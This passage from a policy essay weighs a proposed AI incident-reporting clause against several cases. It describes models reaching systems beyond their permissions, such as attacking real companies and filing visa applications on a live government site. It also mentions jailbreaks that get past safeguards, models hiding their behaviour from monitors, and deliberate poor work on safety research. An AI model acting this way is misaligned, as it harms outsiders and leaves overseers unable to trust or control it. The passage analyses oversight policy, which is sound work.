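A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. In June 2026 Amazon's researchers used one to make Anthropic's Fable 5 find security flaws. The model did what its users meant it to do, so this was not an incident under the first part of the definition. The better reading is that the users got around the safeguards, which were there to limit the model's answers, though someone could argue that the model itself got around a control meant to "monitor" it.

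The clause would also have let the government suspend Fable only if officials could show that serious harm was likely to follow immediately. That would have been difficult if, as Anthropic says, older and weaker models could find the same flaws. People who believe the Commerce Department's account will see this as a failure of the clause. But users find jailbreaks constantly, and if each one had to be reported, reports about models acting on their own would be hard to pick out. A separate rule could cover jailbreaks that help with the most dangerous tasks, such as making biological weapons.

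*Misuse of a downloadable model.* If a criminal downloads a model, strips out its safeguards and uses it to attack a company, the attack is not an incident under the clause. The developer can't see what happens on other people's computers, so it would have nothing to report, and it couldn't obey an order to switch the model off. Victims are better placed to report such attacks, and CIRCIA will require some of them to do so once its rules exist.

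If a six-person company adapts a downloaded model to test its customers' security, and the model attacks a business that isn't a customer, the company must notify the agency, however much computing power went into the model. The company may not know it has this duty. If the model wrecks only the company's own servers, the company doesn't have to report it. At small companies, the clause would therefore miss the kind of early warning that OpenAI had in May. A duty to report these events might be reasonable later, when the agency knows how many there are.

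### Objections to a wide duty

By a rough estimate, a wide definition would produce some hundreds of notices a year for the whole industry, far fewer than NASA receives from aviation, although the usual complaint is that it produces too many. Anthropic's search found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or one in 47,000. At that rate, a developer that made a million such runs a year would send about 21 notices. California alleges that OpenAI officials admitted to more than 80 losses of control, and The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. The estimate is probably too low, since developers find more incidents when they look harder.

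The bigger uncertainty is how many notices customers' agents would trigger. If an agent working for one business changes something at another, the developer must file a notice once it learns of the change. Agents now do so much work that this could happen thousands of times a year. The agency could move trivial cases into the quarterly summaries, but it would need staff to read enough notices to know which cases are trivial. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study that preceded SB 53, predicted that governments would have trouble finding the resources to monitor reports, according to Inside Global Tech (2025).

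A second objection is that companies will test less if testing leads to reports. The exemption for tests answers most of this objection, because a well-contained test produces no reports however badly the model behaves. A developer would also gain little by skipping tests, since the duty covers training and ordinary use. The clause does penalize poorly contained tests. Outside reviews could delay work for days or weeks, and some companies might decide that a risky test is not worth the trouble. That would be a loss if the test would have revealed a dangerous ability before release. Anthropic took a similar step voluntarily on July 23, when it stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records.

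Concealment is a more serious problem, because the clock starts when staff learn the facts, so a company can avoid reporting by not looking. The rule on restarting makes this worse, because an engineer who writes up an alert may be halting a colleague's project. Aviation's bargain helps only partly, because it protects pilots from losing their licenses, while an AI company fears lawsuits and bad publicity at least as much as a fine, and the clause does not stop anyone from suing over the underlying facts. The agency also cannot count on victims to notice, as the Anthropic cases showed.

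The clause therefore relies on several people knowing about the same event. An engineer or outside tester can report it directly, and investigators can compare the logs with what the company reported. None of this helps if the model hides its behavior from everyone. Reports could fall because models had become safer or because they had become better at avoiding notice, and the agency would need its own tests to tell which.

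Companies also worry about trade secrets, which existing laws and bills already protect fairly well. SB 53 tells state agencies to consider the risk to trade secrets before sharing reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would limit access to officials with a specific need to know. But too much secrecy could keep anyone outside the agency from learning anything. NASA can publish a pilot's mistake anonymously because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so readers could often guess which one a summary described. Near misses should stay anonymous even so, but when a model has harmed an outsider, it would be better for investigators to publish a full account, with names. The NTSB does this for airline accidents, and the airlines it names continue to operate.

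The last objection is that the clause fits the events of 2026 too closely. The five events above are a lenient test, because anyone drafting in December 2026 already knows about them. A slightly harder test is an event unlike a hacking exercise. Hoefer describes a model that Anthropic had asked to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy would not load, so the model used the real form on the State Department's website. In May and August it submitted 20 unfinished visa applications, none of which the department processed. The clause covers this, since Anthropic did not mean the model to reach the real site. A report would have been worth the trouble, even if some people would call it a false alarm, because the model had mistaken a real system for a practice one, much as Anthropic's models did when they attacked real companies.

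The clause applies only when a model touches something it shouldn't. It would not cover a model that gave a nurse the wrong dose while doing its job, or one that deliberately did poor work on safety research using only the files it had permission to use. The agency could add either kind of event by rule, but only after somebody had noticed one.
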